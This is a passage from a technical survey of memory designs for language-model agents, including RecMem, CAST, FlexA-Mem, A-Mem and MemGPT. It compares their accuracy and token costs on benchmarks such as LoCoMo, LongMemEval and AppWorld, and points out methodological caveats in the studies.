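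A fixed-size memory can also be part of a model's internal design. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares four such models with standard attention, which keeps access to every earlier token. When the next token depended on something earlier in the text, the fixed-size models gave the correct token roughly 11–20% less probability on average. All the models were similarly bad at predicting a detail the first time it appeared, so the difference probably comes from recall.

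If the agent can keep the source text, it can reread it when the question arrives. *MemReread* (2026) takes this approach because agents like MemAgent can't recover evidence they have discarded, or reliably tell whether a missing fact was overwritten, appears later in the text or doesn't exist. FlexA-Mem can also reread the source because it keeps all the raw text.

### Remembering what is still to be done

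An agent partway through a project has to remember which steps it has finished, which are waiting for something else and which the user has cancelled. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for memory of things one still intends to do. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested it in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* with simulated purchasing projects of 10 or 15 steps, such as selecting a vendor, obtaining an insurance certificate and placing the order.

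Each episode has 44 user messages. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and sometimes asks for a step before its prerequisites are complete. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and a new work-order number. If the user mentions a finished step again, the agent should confirm that it is done. It should repeat the step only if the user explicitly orders it to. The agent fails the episode if it makes a single mistake.

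The main model was Qwen3-235B, run without step-by-step reasoning for 128 episodes per condition. All agents received the original plan. The two retrieval-only agents also received the last two exchanges and their search results. One retrieved the five past exchanges most similar to the current message, and the other used Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations.

| Record available to the agent | Success, 10 steps | Success, 15 steps |
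|---|---|---|
| Similarity search only | 0 of 128 | 2 of 128 |
| Mem0 only | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Full transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Transcript and Mem0 | 43% | 45% |
| Transcript and an accurate checklist | 55% | 59% |
| Transcript and similarity search | 67% | 71% |
| Transcript and the agent's own status list | 70% | 79% |

The strict scoring makes the retrieval-only agents look worse than they were on most messages. The agent left out 157 required steps across the 128 ten-step episodes (about 1.2 per episode) when it used similarity search alone, and 35 when it had the full transcript.

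Similarity is still the wrong test of what the agent needs. A request to place the order resembles earlier messages about the order, but whether the agent may place it can depend on an insurance certificate and a budget code. Search may return the record of one and miss the other, and the agent then can't tell whether the missing step is unfinished or its record just wasn't retrieved. An old request for a step also scores just as high on similarity after the user cancels the step. Zhang and colleagues found that the retrieved exchanges didn't cover everything relevant to a request or mark which work was complete.

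Search did help when the agent also kept the transcript. In the ten-step projects, wrongly repeated steps fell from 70 to 34, because search often put the original receipt next to the new request. Mem0 brought no such improvement, even though its extracted facts often named the finished step and its receipt number. The agent seems to have responded more to its own earlier words than to a paraphrase.

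Each step has one of four statuses (to do, blocked, done or cancelled), so the status of 15 steps fits in 30 bits, however long the conversation gets. A fixed-size memory could hold enough to answer a question about any step. But the agent also has to act on the record, and it often repeated steps that the accurate checklist marked as done. It did better with a status list it wrote itself, although nobody checked that list. Both agents still had the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show how well a short status list would work alone.

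When a separate program tracked the steps and told the agent what each request required, success rose to 84% and 87%. Reasoning before each reply also helped. With the transcript alone, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rates to 80% and 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 32 of its episodes when the plan stated that each step should happen only once. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the retrieval-only agents with reasoning. Reasoning can't restore a receipt that the search failed to return, but an agent that ran a separate search for each prerequisite might find it.

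## RecMem: keeping events and extracting facts from them

MemAgent takes notes to answer a question it has already been given, but an assistant usually has to store information before its user asks about it. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for this situation, which keeps every exchange word for word and adds two smaller stores, one for summaries of events and one for facts. One precursor is Generative Agents (2023), a simulated town in which, according to Du, 25 characters stored timestamped observations and reflected on them.

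Systems such as Mem0 call a language model after every message to look for facts. RecMem waits until a topic has come up several times, which avoids most of these calls. It never deletes an exchange, so its capacity budget limits only what the model reads when it answers.

### From exchanges to summaries and facts

RecMem stores each user message together with the assistant's reply and the time. A small model turns this exchange into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. RecMem compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

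cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

When a new exchange arrives, RecMem goes through these steps:

1. **Merge.** It finds the most similar event summary. If the similarity is at least 0.7, a language model checks that both concern the same topic and rewrites the summary to include the new exchange.
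2. **Count.** If there is nothing to merge with, RecMem counts the stored exchanges with a similarity of at least 0.7. If there are fewer than five, it does nothing more.
3. **Summarise.** If there are enough, a language model reads them in order of time and writes a few short summaries, one per topic.
4. **Extract.** A language model then reads each new summary, the exchanges behind it and any related facts already in memory. It writes down useful details that the summary left out and any changes to the older facts.

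Dai and colleagues use these thresholds for casual conversation, and 0.6 and four exchanges for longer, task-oriented chats. Their worked example needs only two similar exchanges, counting the new one:

| Exchange | Similar exchanges, including this one | What RecMem does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a birthday cake | 1 | Stores the exchange |
| Washing dark jeans | 1 | Stores the exchange |
| The birthday cake again | 2 | Stores the exchange, writes a summary and extracts facts |

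The summary records that the user is preparing a cake order for her sister Mia and that the assistant suggested a way to order safely given an allergy. The extracted facts are that the user has a sister named Mia, that Mia is allergic to peanuts, and that the user plans to order from a shop called SweetLeaf.

If the user mentions the cake again, RecMem updates the existing summary instead of adding a new one, so that a topic that comes up for months doesn't end up with many overlapping summaries. But a summary becomes broader and vaguer as it absorbs more exchanges, so it matches a question about one detail less closely. Dai and colleagues use a separate fact store for this reason. "What is Mia allergic to?" may not be very similar to a long summary about a party, but it is close to "Mia is allergic to peanuts".

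The design may not fully solve this problem. Dai and colleagues write that RecMem extracts facts when it creates a summary, but they don't say whether it does so again after a merge. If it doesn't, details that arrive later never become separate facts, although the original exchanges still contain them.

To answer a question, RecMem retrieves the ten exchanges, five summaries and ten facts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The language model answers from these 25 entries.

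Repetition is an imperfect sign of importance. If Alice mentions her penicillin allergy once, RecMem keeps the exchange but probably never turns it into a fact. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the raw exchange as a backup. The notebook-and-student model would use predictability instead of repetition.

### Facts about one person

The fact "Mia is allergic to peanuts" is shorter than the exchange it came from and easier to find. It covers only one person, so unlike the Room's "laptops are on desks", it doesn't save space by replacing many events.

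Dai and colleagues even instruct the language model to record dated events as facts, in the form "On 2023-05-22, the user ...". Tulving would have called these episodic. RecMem's results therefore show the value of short, separate entries more than the value of generalising. Some of the facts generalise across occasions, though not across people. If a user always chooses vegetarian restaurants, a single entry about this preference can help the agent with restaurants she has never mentioned.

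### Accuracy and cost on LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Dai and colleagues tested RecMem on two sets of conversations that researchers often use to compare memory systems. One set, LoCoMo, has ten conversations averaging about 16,000 tokens, each between two people over several sessions. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 841 LoCoMo questions about a single fact, 282 that draw on several sessions, 321 about time and 96 that also need outside knowledge. Most studies leave out a further 446 trick questions.

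LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens of chats with an assistant. Some questions are about facts that have changed. For 30 questions, the history doesn't contain the answer, so the assistant should say that it doesn't know.

In both tests, another language model judges whether each answer is right. The usual alternative, measuring word overlap with the reference answer, depends too much on phrasing. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 when the reference answer is "Sweden". Changing only the answering instructions raised one model's average on LoCoMo from 18.7 to 52.9. Incorrect reference answers can still distort a judge's results, and annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 LoCoMo questions that had them.

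These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model. Token counts are in thousands, and "build" is the average cost of constructing the memory for one conversation:

| Memory | LoCoMo: correct | Build | Per question | LongMemEval-S: correct | Build | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 84.2% | 0 | 31.5 | 66.2% | 0 | 112.3 |
| Plain search | 54.4% | 0 | 6.3 | 67.0% | 0 | 11.9 |
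| Mem0 | 62.9% | 1,521 | 2.1 | 71.2% | 1,627 | 2.0 |
| MemoryOS | 67.6% | 401 | 5.0 | 74.4% | 669 | 9.2 |
| RecMem | 81.1% | 193 | 2.8 | 76.8% | 365 | 5.9 |

RecMem scored higher than the other memory systems, including A-Mem, which links its notes to each other, and used far fewer tokens to build its memory. On LoCoMo, reading the whole conversation was still more accurate. Reading everything also uses fewer tokens if the user asks only a few questions, because RecMem has to build its memory first. RecMem makes up for those tokens after seven questions about a LoCoMo conversation, or four about a LongMemEval-S history. LongMemEval-S has only one question per history, so RecMem used about three times as many tokens there as reading everything.

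RecMem's clearest advantage on LongMemEval-S was on questions about time, where it scored 68.4% and the next best system scored 62.4%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the way RecMem gathers exchanges on the same topic, however far apart they are, and puts them in order before summarising them.

The plain search in the table was a weak baseline. It split conversations into chunks of about 2,048 tokens and retrieved three for LoCoMo or five for LongMemEval-S. Bao and colleagues tested a better version, RAW-RAG, which doesn't use a language model to write summaries or extract facts. It splits the conversation into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and finds the 128 most similar to the question. Another model, called a reranker, then compares each window with the question and selects the best 15.

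Using GPT-4.1-mini and the same embedding model as RecMem, RAW-RAG scored 93.7% on LoCoMo and 87.5% on LongMemEval-S. Bao and colleagues took RecMem's scores from Dai and colleagues' paper rather than running RecMem themselves, but they matched the test conditions. The two versions of plain search are 39 points apart on LoCoMo, about twice the gap between the best and worst memory systems in the table. RecMem's lead over plain search therefore isn't good evidence that summaries and facts are necessary. RecMem has no reranker, so it might also gain from better retrieval.

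### What each store adds

Dai and colleagues also removed one store at a time and repeated the LoCoMo test with GPT-4.1-mini:

| What RecMem answers from | Entries retrieved | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges, summaries and facts | 25 | 81.1% |
| Exchanges and facts | 20 | 79.9% |
| Exchanges and facts, with facts extracted without summaries | 20 | 74.2% |
| Exchanges and summaries | 15 | 70.6% |
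| Summaries and facts | 15 | 51.9% |

These comparisons did not hold the budget equal. When Dai and colleagues removed a store, they did not replace its entries with more from the other stores, so removing the facts took away ten entries and removing the summaries took away only five. Some of the 10.5 points lost without facts may be due to having fewer entries to read.

A fairer test would fill the ten empty places with more exchanges. Dai and colleagues found that retrieving more than ten exchanges brought little improvement, which suggests that the facts add something more exchanges would not. But the facts were still available in that test, so they could already have supplied what the extra exchanges would have added.

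A simpler explanation for the large loss without raw exchanges is that they are the only record of anything the user mentioned just once or twice, so removing them deletes much of the conversation. The result doesn't show that an exchange is a better use of space than a fact when both contain the answer.

Event summaries seem to be more useful for extracting facts than for answering questions. Leaving them out of the final prompt lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but accuracy fell another 5.7 points when the language model also extracted facts without them. The summaries probably help the model identify which details are still missing. If so, an agent with little room in its prompt could use summaries to extract facts, then leave them out when it answers.

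### CAST: events organised by character and scene

RecMem groups exchanges by meaning alone. *CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses who was involved, when and where, an idea from the theory of drama. It groups messages into a scene when they are close in at least two of time, place and topic. Each person has a profile that lists their scenes in order. People who speak in a scene are main characters, and people the speakers only mention are supporting characters.

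In the paper's example, Caroline tells Melanie that Gina's team won first place the night before with a piece called "Finding Freedom". The scene goes into Gina's profile even though she isn't there. Someone later asks what Gina performed when her team won. An ordinary search may favour later remarks that Gina likes contemporary dance, which resemble the question but don't name the piece.

CAST's semantic memory is a knowledge graph linked to the original passages, and follows an existing system called HippoRAG. CAST searches this graph and the scenes separately, then moves any passage that both searches find to the top of the graph's list. It never adds a passage that the graph search missed. With the default setting of five passages, CAST can use the scenes to move up the conversation about "Finding Freedom" only if it is already among the five from the graph search.

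CAST improved on HippoRAG mainly in the largest group of LoCoMo questions. Ma and colleagues call this group "open", but their scores suggest that they mixed up the labels. CAST's 81.21% corresponds to 683 right answers out of 841, while the closest possible score on 96 questions is 81.25%. The table uses the corrected labels, and the totals weight each type by its number of questions:

| Type of question | Number | HippoRAG | CAST |
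|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 841 | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Several sessions | 282 | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| Time | 321 | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| Outside knowledge | 96 | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| All | 1,540 | 63.7% | 72.2% |

The scenes may not account for most of this gain. CAST reads each message together with the one before and the one after. Without those surrounding messages, its score on the largest group fell by 13.4 points, as much as its lead over HippoRAG there. On three sets of stories written to test episodic memory, where scenes should help most, CAST led by 1.8 and 2.6 points on two and trailed by 0.7 on the third.

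CAST's total is almost the same as RecMem's 72.5% with the same answering model, GPT-4o-mini, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. Mem0's total, for example, is 48.6% in Ma and colleagues' tests and 58.6% in Dai and colleagues', although both used GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues also told their judge to be generous and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference answer.

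### Errors in summaries and extracted facts

Both RecMem and CAST depend on a language model to condense conversations. Du calls such consolidation "fragile and hard to validate". A rare but important instruction, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive one summary and disappear by the third, without anyone noticing until the agent needs it.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured such errors using conversations with 20 simulated users. They knew in advance the 14,948 facts and events that a memory should record:

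| System | Share recorded | Accuracy of entries | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 94% | 35% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 74% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 82% | 54% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 37% | 67% |

The systems mostly failed by leaving things out. They made a wrong update in about 1% of cases or fewer, although Chen and colleagues point out that a system can't wrongly update a fact it never recorded. MemOS did best, but several of the test's researchers also worked on MemOS.

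Repeated rewriting can make memories worse even when every experience behind them is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested this with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The researchers had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. Lessons about solving puzzles are probably easier to distort than a fact such as Mia's allergy, but RecMem's event summaries go through the same kind of repeated rewriting.

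One reply to the objection is to check each change as the agent makes it. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to update a memory. A second language model scores whether each update includes the important new information, preserves what was already correct and adds nothing unsupported. Training then favours the better of several possible updates to the same memory.

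In their tests, 8.08% of the trained model's updates left out something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% invented one. The best rates among the other systems were about 13.5%, 0.67% and 0.02%. At the trained model's rate, an agent that made 50 updates would still leave out something important in about four of them. On Chen and colleagues' test, the model recorded 57% of what it should have. Its combined score for completeness and accuracy was 69.5. Yang and colleagues present this as the best so far, but they leave out MemOS, which had scored 79.7.

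Another reply is that extraction causes fewer wrong answers than retrieval does. *EvalMem* (2026) examined seven memory systems on LoCoMo and traced each wrong answer to one or more causes. Storage problems contributed to wrong answers on 7.7% of all questions, and retrieval problems on 22.1%. These figures are consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, because a system can lose many facts that no question needs. It is also hard to tell which step failed. An ordinary search found only 70% of the needed facts that were in memory, while a more thorough one found 96%, so an audit that relied on the ordinary search would count many retrieval failures as missing facts.

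The simplest protection is to keep the original text, as RecMem does. To test how much the stored text limits an agent, Bao and colleagues used the known answer to each question to select the best entries from a system's whole memory. The two systems that kept raw conversation scored about 57.5%, close to the 61.6% possible with the original evidence. Systems that replaced the conversation with their own text scored lower.

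The agent might not use the original text even though RecMem keeps it. If a summary contradicts the exchange it came from, RecMem's language model receives both only when the search returns both. Dai and colleagues instruct the model to favor the most recent memory when two conflict. This is sensible when Alice has moved her pills, but it could also lead the model to use a newly rewritten summary over a correct older exchange.

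## FlexA-Mem: different memory contents compared at equal token budgets

When Dai and colleagues removed one of RecMem's stores, the language model also had fewer entries to read, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from the shorter prompt. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their own memory design, FlexA-Mem, with eleven others using the same language model (GPT-5.4 mini) and the same limit on the tokens it reads in one call.

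At 4,000 tokens, the best memory for answering questions was one of the worst for carrying out tasks. The questions come from LongMemEval, which also served to test RecMem. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The table shows the percentage of right answers or completed tasks:

| What the model sees of the past | LongMemEval | AppWorld, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of raw text that match by keyword | 78.4 | 20.2 |
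| A timeline of short records | 41.4 | 63.7 |
| A-Mem notes | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| A running summary plus A-Mem notes | 50.7 | 54.2 |
| FlexA-Mem | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| Everything, with no limit | 88.4 | 78.6 |

Keyword search scored 37 points higher than the timeline on the questions but 43.5 points lower on the tasks. FlexA-Mem does well on both because it shows a timeline and fills the remaining space with raw text, which it selects differently for questions and tasks.

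The budget covers everything the model reads in one call, including its instructions, the question or task, and the memory. It does not limit storage, so these scores can help decide which memory to show the model but not which to keep in storage.

### Why a task needs a record of its own steps

AppWorld simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, which the agent solves by writing code that calls the apps' 457 commands. Tests then check the state of the apps. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) note in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* that these tests also detect unwanted changes, so an agent that pays the right person but also deletes an unrelated message would fail.

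The tasks are long. *TabAgent* (2026) reports that the ordinary ones take 42.5 calls on average and 244 at most. Most commands also require a login. The instructions in *DAEDALUS* (2026) tell the agent to log in to each app, keep the access token and pass it to every later call. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *ACON* that losing a single file path or command argument can derail the whole task.

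Keyword search did no better than chance at finding the detail that the agent used next. Xu and colleagues ranked stored pieces by how well their keywords matched the task and the latest steps. This ranking placed the detail in the top five in 22.4% of cases, compared with 22.2% for a random order.

The agents with other memories mostly failed by repeating preparatory steps. Of the failures that Xu and colleagues analysed at 4,000 tokens, 90% were loops of logging in and rereading documentation. GPT-5.4 mini read so much documentation that its history exceeded the budget before the first login in 87.5% of runs. When agents with these memories declared a task complete, they were right about as often as the agent with FlexA-Mem.

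Xu and colleagues raised the limit from 60 steps to 150 on 56 tasks. The agents that used keyword search, kept only the newest steps, or hid old outputs completed the same number of tasks as before. The agent with FlexA-Mem completed 80.4% of the tasks, up from 64.3%.

### What FlexA-Mem stores and shows

FlexA-Mem divides the history into units of about 1,000 tokens for an agent's steps, or up to about 2,000 for a conversation. A language model writes one record of at most 80 words for each unit. The raw text stays unchanged, and FlexA-Mem never rewrites an old record to fit a new one. It then builds a new memory for each call:

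1. **The timeline.** It lists the records in order. If they take up too much space, a language model merges up to four of the oldest into one.
2. **The latest steps.** An agent also sees its newest steps in full, usually within a quarter of the budget. This part doesn't apply to questions about old conversations.
3. **Recovered detail.** Raw text from older units fills the space that is left.

FlexA-Mem recovers detail in two ways. For questions, it cuts the whole history into pieces of up to 150 tokens and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives rare words more weight. It then adds the highest-ranked pieces until the space runs out. For tasks, it looks for whole units whose records are similar in meaning to the task and the newest steps. It also considers units linked to these and the units just before and after them.

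It can show each of these units as raw text, as an excerpt or only as its record in the timeline. An excerpt is the record plus up to 300 tokens quoted word for word from the unit's best-matching pieces. Under a rule Xu and colleagues call "fit-or-degrade", it goes through the units in order of relevance and shows each one in the most detailed form that still fits.

As an illustration with invented lengths, suppose three units have records of 80 tokens each, and FlexA-Mem can add either 1,400 or 900 tokens of detail. Raw text or an excerpt replaces the record in the timeline, so its cost is its own length minus 80:

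| Unit, most relevant first | Extra cost as raw text | Extra cost as an excerpt | With 1,400 tokens left | With 900 tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in to Venmo | 1,000 | 300 | Raw text | Excerpt |
| Reading Venmo's documentation | 1,170 | 300 | Excerpt | Excerpt |
| Listing phone contacts | 1,020 | 300 | Record only | Excerpt |

With a budget of 1,400 tokens, the raw text of the login takes 1,000 and leaves 400. The documentation then fits only as an excerpt, and the remaining 100 tokens are too few for an excerpt of the contacts. With 900 tokens, the raw text of the login doesn't fit, and all three units get excerpts.

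The contacts therefore get more detail when there is less space, because the rule never shortens a more relevant unit to make room for a less relevant one. This isn't always the best use of a budget. On LongMemEval at 4,000 tokens, giving every selected unit an excerpt was 6.1 points more accurate than fit-or-degrade.

One AppWorld run shows how an excerpt can help. The task was to make a user's Venmo friends match the friends in their phone. At step 16, the agent had 1,712 tokens for memory, which held five records and two excerpts. The record of steps 12 to 14 showed that both logins had returned access tokens, but didn't include the names the agent had given them. An excerpt included the code with those names. The agent checked that the tokens still existed, never logged in again and submitted its work at step 22. With A-Mem, keyword search or only the newest steps, the agent was still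 working at step 60 and had read documentation 74 to 109 times.

### Which part of the memory matters for which work

Xu and colleagues removed or changed one part of FlexA-Mem at a time, using the version that recovers whole units. The numbers are changes in percentage points:

| Change | AppWorld, 4,000 | AppWorld, 6,000 | LongMemEval, 4,000 | LongMemEval, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timeline | −15.5 | −10.1 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
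| No recovered detail | −1.8 | −8.3 | −28.2 | −12.3 |
| Detail from random units | −0.6 | −1.8 | −47.5 | −40.9 |

Removing the timeline hurt performance on the tasks but made little difference on the questions, where more raw text filled the freed space. Removing the detail hurt performance on the questions most. On AppWorld, taking the detail from relevant units rather than random ones made little difference, probably because the agent can look most things up again once it knows what it has done.

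The timeline can be useful even if no language model writes it. Xu and colleagues replaced the written records with a log generated from the agent's actions by fixed rules. At 4,000 tokens, the agent completed 61.3% of the ordinary tasks with the log and 67.3% with the written records, a gap that could be due to chance. At 6,000 tokens, the completion rate stayed at 61.3% with the log but reached 75.0% with the written records. A designer with a very small token budget could therefore start with the log, which takes very little computation to produce.

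### A-Mem: whole notes need space

Wujiang Xu led both the FlexA-Mem study and the earlier work on A-Mem. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model gives each new memory keywords, tags and a short description, then links it to similar memories. The model may also rewrite the descriptions and tags of those older memories. To answer a question, A-Mem retrieves the memories closest to it in meaning.

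The original tests did not use equal token budgets. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, A-Mem used about 2,500 tokens per question, MemoryBank about 430, and MemGPT about 17,000. *Memory Tax* (2026) points out that retrieving the same number of entries from each system can still mean very different amounts of text, because entries vary in length.

In the equal-budget comparison, A-Mem's accuracy on LongMemEval rose steeply with the budget:

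| Budget in tokens | A-Mem | Raw units, no notes | Raw pieces, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 71.6 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| 16,000 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| 32,000 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |

With a 32,000-token budget, A-Mem was as accurate as a model that read the whole history. Most of the rise in its accuracy with larger budgets seems to come from the size of the entries. In this comparison, A-Mem retrieves raw units of up to about 2,000 tokens, so only one or two fit into the smallest budget and about fifteen into the largest. The accuracy of plain search over the same units, with no notes or links, rose almost as much. A-Mem's written notes add at most two points here, but with an 8,000-token budget A-Mem used about a million tokens per question, mostly to build the memory, while plain search used 7,800.

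On AppWorld at 4,000 tokens, A-Mem showed fewer than one note per call on average, because a single note was often too long to fit. Xu and colleagues displayed the same notes using the fit-or-degrade rule, which could add excerpts. This raised the agent's completion rate on the ordinary tasks by 10.7 points. Because the notes were the same, this is their clearest evidence for choosing the level of detail at reading time. The agent still completed far fewer tasks than with FlexA-Mem, which also shows the timeline.

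The design that combines A-Mem with a running summary gives the summary a preset share of the memory space, 70% on tasks and 50% on questions, and fills the rest with A-Mem notes. Adding the summary more than doubled A-Mem's completion rate on ordinary AppWorld tasks at 4,000 tokens, but it did not improve results on LongMemEval.

### MemGPT: letting the model manage its own memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the language model decide what to bring back. It compares the context window to a computer's main memory and outside storage to its disk. The window contains a fixed block for key facts and a queue of recent messages, headed by a summary of older ones. When the window is about 70% full, the system warns the model, which can then save what it needs. When it is full, the system removes a batch of old messages and updates the summary. The removed messages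 stay in storage, where the model can search them by calling a function.

Packer and colleagues tested GPT-4 with questions about earlier chats. It answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the chats and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the original messages. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

Xu and colleagues tested Sculptor, a newer design than MemGPT in which the model also uses tools to hide, restore and search parts of its history. They didn't test MemGPT itself. At 4,000 tokens, Sculptor scored 26.2% on ordinary AppWorld tasks and 33.9% on LongMemEval. They argue that agents rarely use such tools unprompted. The tool descriptions also count against the budget, which may be why Sculptor's LongMemEval score rose to 75.9% at 8,000 tokens.

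### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Xu and colleagues finished designing FlexA-Mem after seeing their main results, so those results could flatter it. To check, they used 147 AppWorld tasks that had played no part in the design. They fixed the code and five predictions before the first run:

| Memory | Completed at 4,000 | Steps per task at 4,000 | Completed at 6,000 | Steps per task at 6,000 |
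|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexA-Mem | 76.9% | 26.9 | 81.6% | 20.7 |
| Timeline only | 76.2% | 32.2 | 79.6% | 28.7 |
| Summary plus A-Mem | 64.6% | 34.8 | 74.1% | 24.4 |
| Old outputs hidden | 38.8% | 41.5 | 70.7% | 24.1 |

An agent with its full history completed 77.6% in 16 steps on average.

Three of the five predictions held. FlexA-Mem beat the summary with A-Mem by 12.2 points at 4,000 tokens, and at both budgets it was no more than five points worse than its variant that recovers pieces. The other two predictions were that FlexA-Mem would beat the summary with A-Mem at 6,000 tokens and that it would beat the timeline alone at the same budget. Neither result was statistically significant, but Xu and colleagues had calculated beforehand that they had only a 36% and a 50% chance, respectively, of confirming these predictions, so the misses are weak evidence against them.

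The near tie with the timeline alone is more informative. Recovered detail saved the agent five to eight steps on these tasks but hardly affected whether it finished them.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a running summary with keeping only the newest steps, on the same 147 tasks but with another model, MiniMax-M3. From 16,000 down to 4,000 tokens, keeping only the newest steps worked as well or slightly better. The summary did better only at the tightest budget, by 72.8% to 42.2%. An overview of earlier steps therefore matters less for some agents than the GPT-5.4 mini results suggest, at least until space is very short.

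Summarizing recent steps also led to more errors. Min and colleagues restarted agents from the same point with either the raw recent steps or a summary that had replaced most of them. The next action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often for agents given the summary. This supports FlexA-Mem's design, which keeps the newest steps word for word and uses records only for older ones.

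### Smaller differences on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real problems in software projects. With 8,000 tokens, FlexA-Mem solved 66.5% of 480 problems. Hiding old outputs gave 64.2%, the summary with A-Mem 62.5%, and keeping only the newest steps 62.3%.

A better memory could add little, because even the full history reached only 67.9%. A coding agent can reopen a file to see what it has changed, so it may depend less on its memory. Without the timeline, FlexA-Mem solved about as many problems but needed 57 steps per problem instead of 44.

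On the 385 problems that Xu and colleagues had not used to choose settings, FlexA-Mem's lead over hiding old outputs was 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, FlexA-Mem was two points behind.

### When condensed text beats the original

In *Retain or Consolidate?*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also fits the reversal between questions and tasks. They gave a model the evidence for each LongMemEval question as either original messages or a condensed note with the same number of tokens. At 32 tokens, the condensed note scored 52% and the original messages 4%. At 256 tokens, the original messages scored 74.5%, about eight points higher than the note.

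FlexA-Mem separates two effects of condensing messages into a note. Condensing helps when it covers evidence that would otherwise not fit, but it tends to lose details when it replaces evidence that would have fitted. At 128 tokens, the note raised the score by 34 points when the original messages didn't all fit and lowered it by four when they did. On LoCoMo, where the evidence is shorter, the original messages caught up with the note at a smaller budget.

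A typical message with evidence in LongMemEval has 59 tokens, so a 4,000-token budget has plenty of room for the right messages if the search finds them. In AppWorld, the agent needs an overview of everything it has done, and the raw history is too long to fit. Condensed records should therefore do worse than raw text on LongMemEval and better on AppWorld, and they did. But Kang and colleagues condensed the evidence only after the question had identified it. Notes written earlier have to be based on a guess about which details will matter.

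In other comparisons, too, notes rarely beat a good search of the original conversation. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with plain search at budgets of 200 to 2,000 tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the best plain search answered 73.2% of LongMemEval questions correctly and the best memory system 69.0%. The memory systems did better on questions whose answer wasn't in the history, and on LongMemEval when a very small model answered.

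Zhou and colleagues also skipped the search and gave the answering model the A-Mem notes that contained the evidence. The model did nearly as well with these notes as with the original messages, so A-Mem had stored the information but often failed to retrieve it. In *MemDelta* (2026), a smaller comparison, Mem0 answered 72.7% of 88 questions correctly and plain search answered 73.9%.

### How far the results carry

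The main scores come from one small model, and the size of the reversal depends on it. Xu and colleagues repeated part of the AppWorld test at 4,000 tokens with two other models as the agent:

| Agent | Keyword search | Old outputs hidden | FlexA-Mem | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.2 | 35.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.6 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |

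Gemini 3.1 Pro completed almost three quarters of the tasks with keyword search. One reason may be that this model reads less before starting work, so it exceeded the budget before its first login in only 54% of runs. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the records in all three cases.

Stronger models may also need less written memory to answer questions. In *MemoryTax* (2026), which used a single LoCoMo conversation, GPT-4o-mini did better with Mem0 than when it read the whole conversation, but GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

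FlexA-Mem also depends on a person to choose how it recovers detail, with whole units for tasks and pieces for questions. Even among questions, the better mode varies. Recovering pieces was 17.6 points more accurate at 4,000 tokens when keyword search ranked the evidence first, but recovering whole units was 26.5 points better when the evidence ranked below twentieth. Nobody knows that rank in advance, and Xu and colleagues found no signal that reliably predicted the better mode. An assistant asked about last month's conversation halfway through a booking would need some way to switch between modes.

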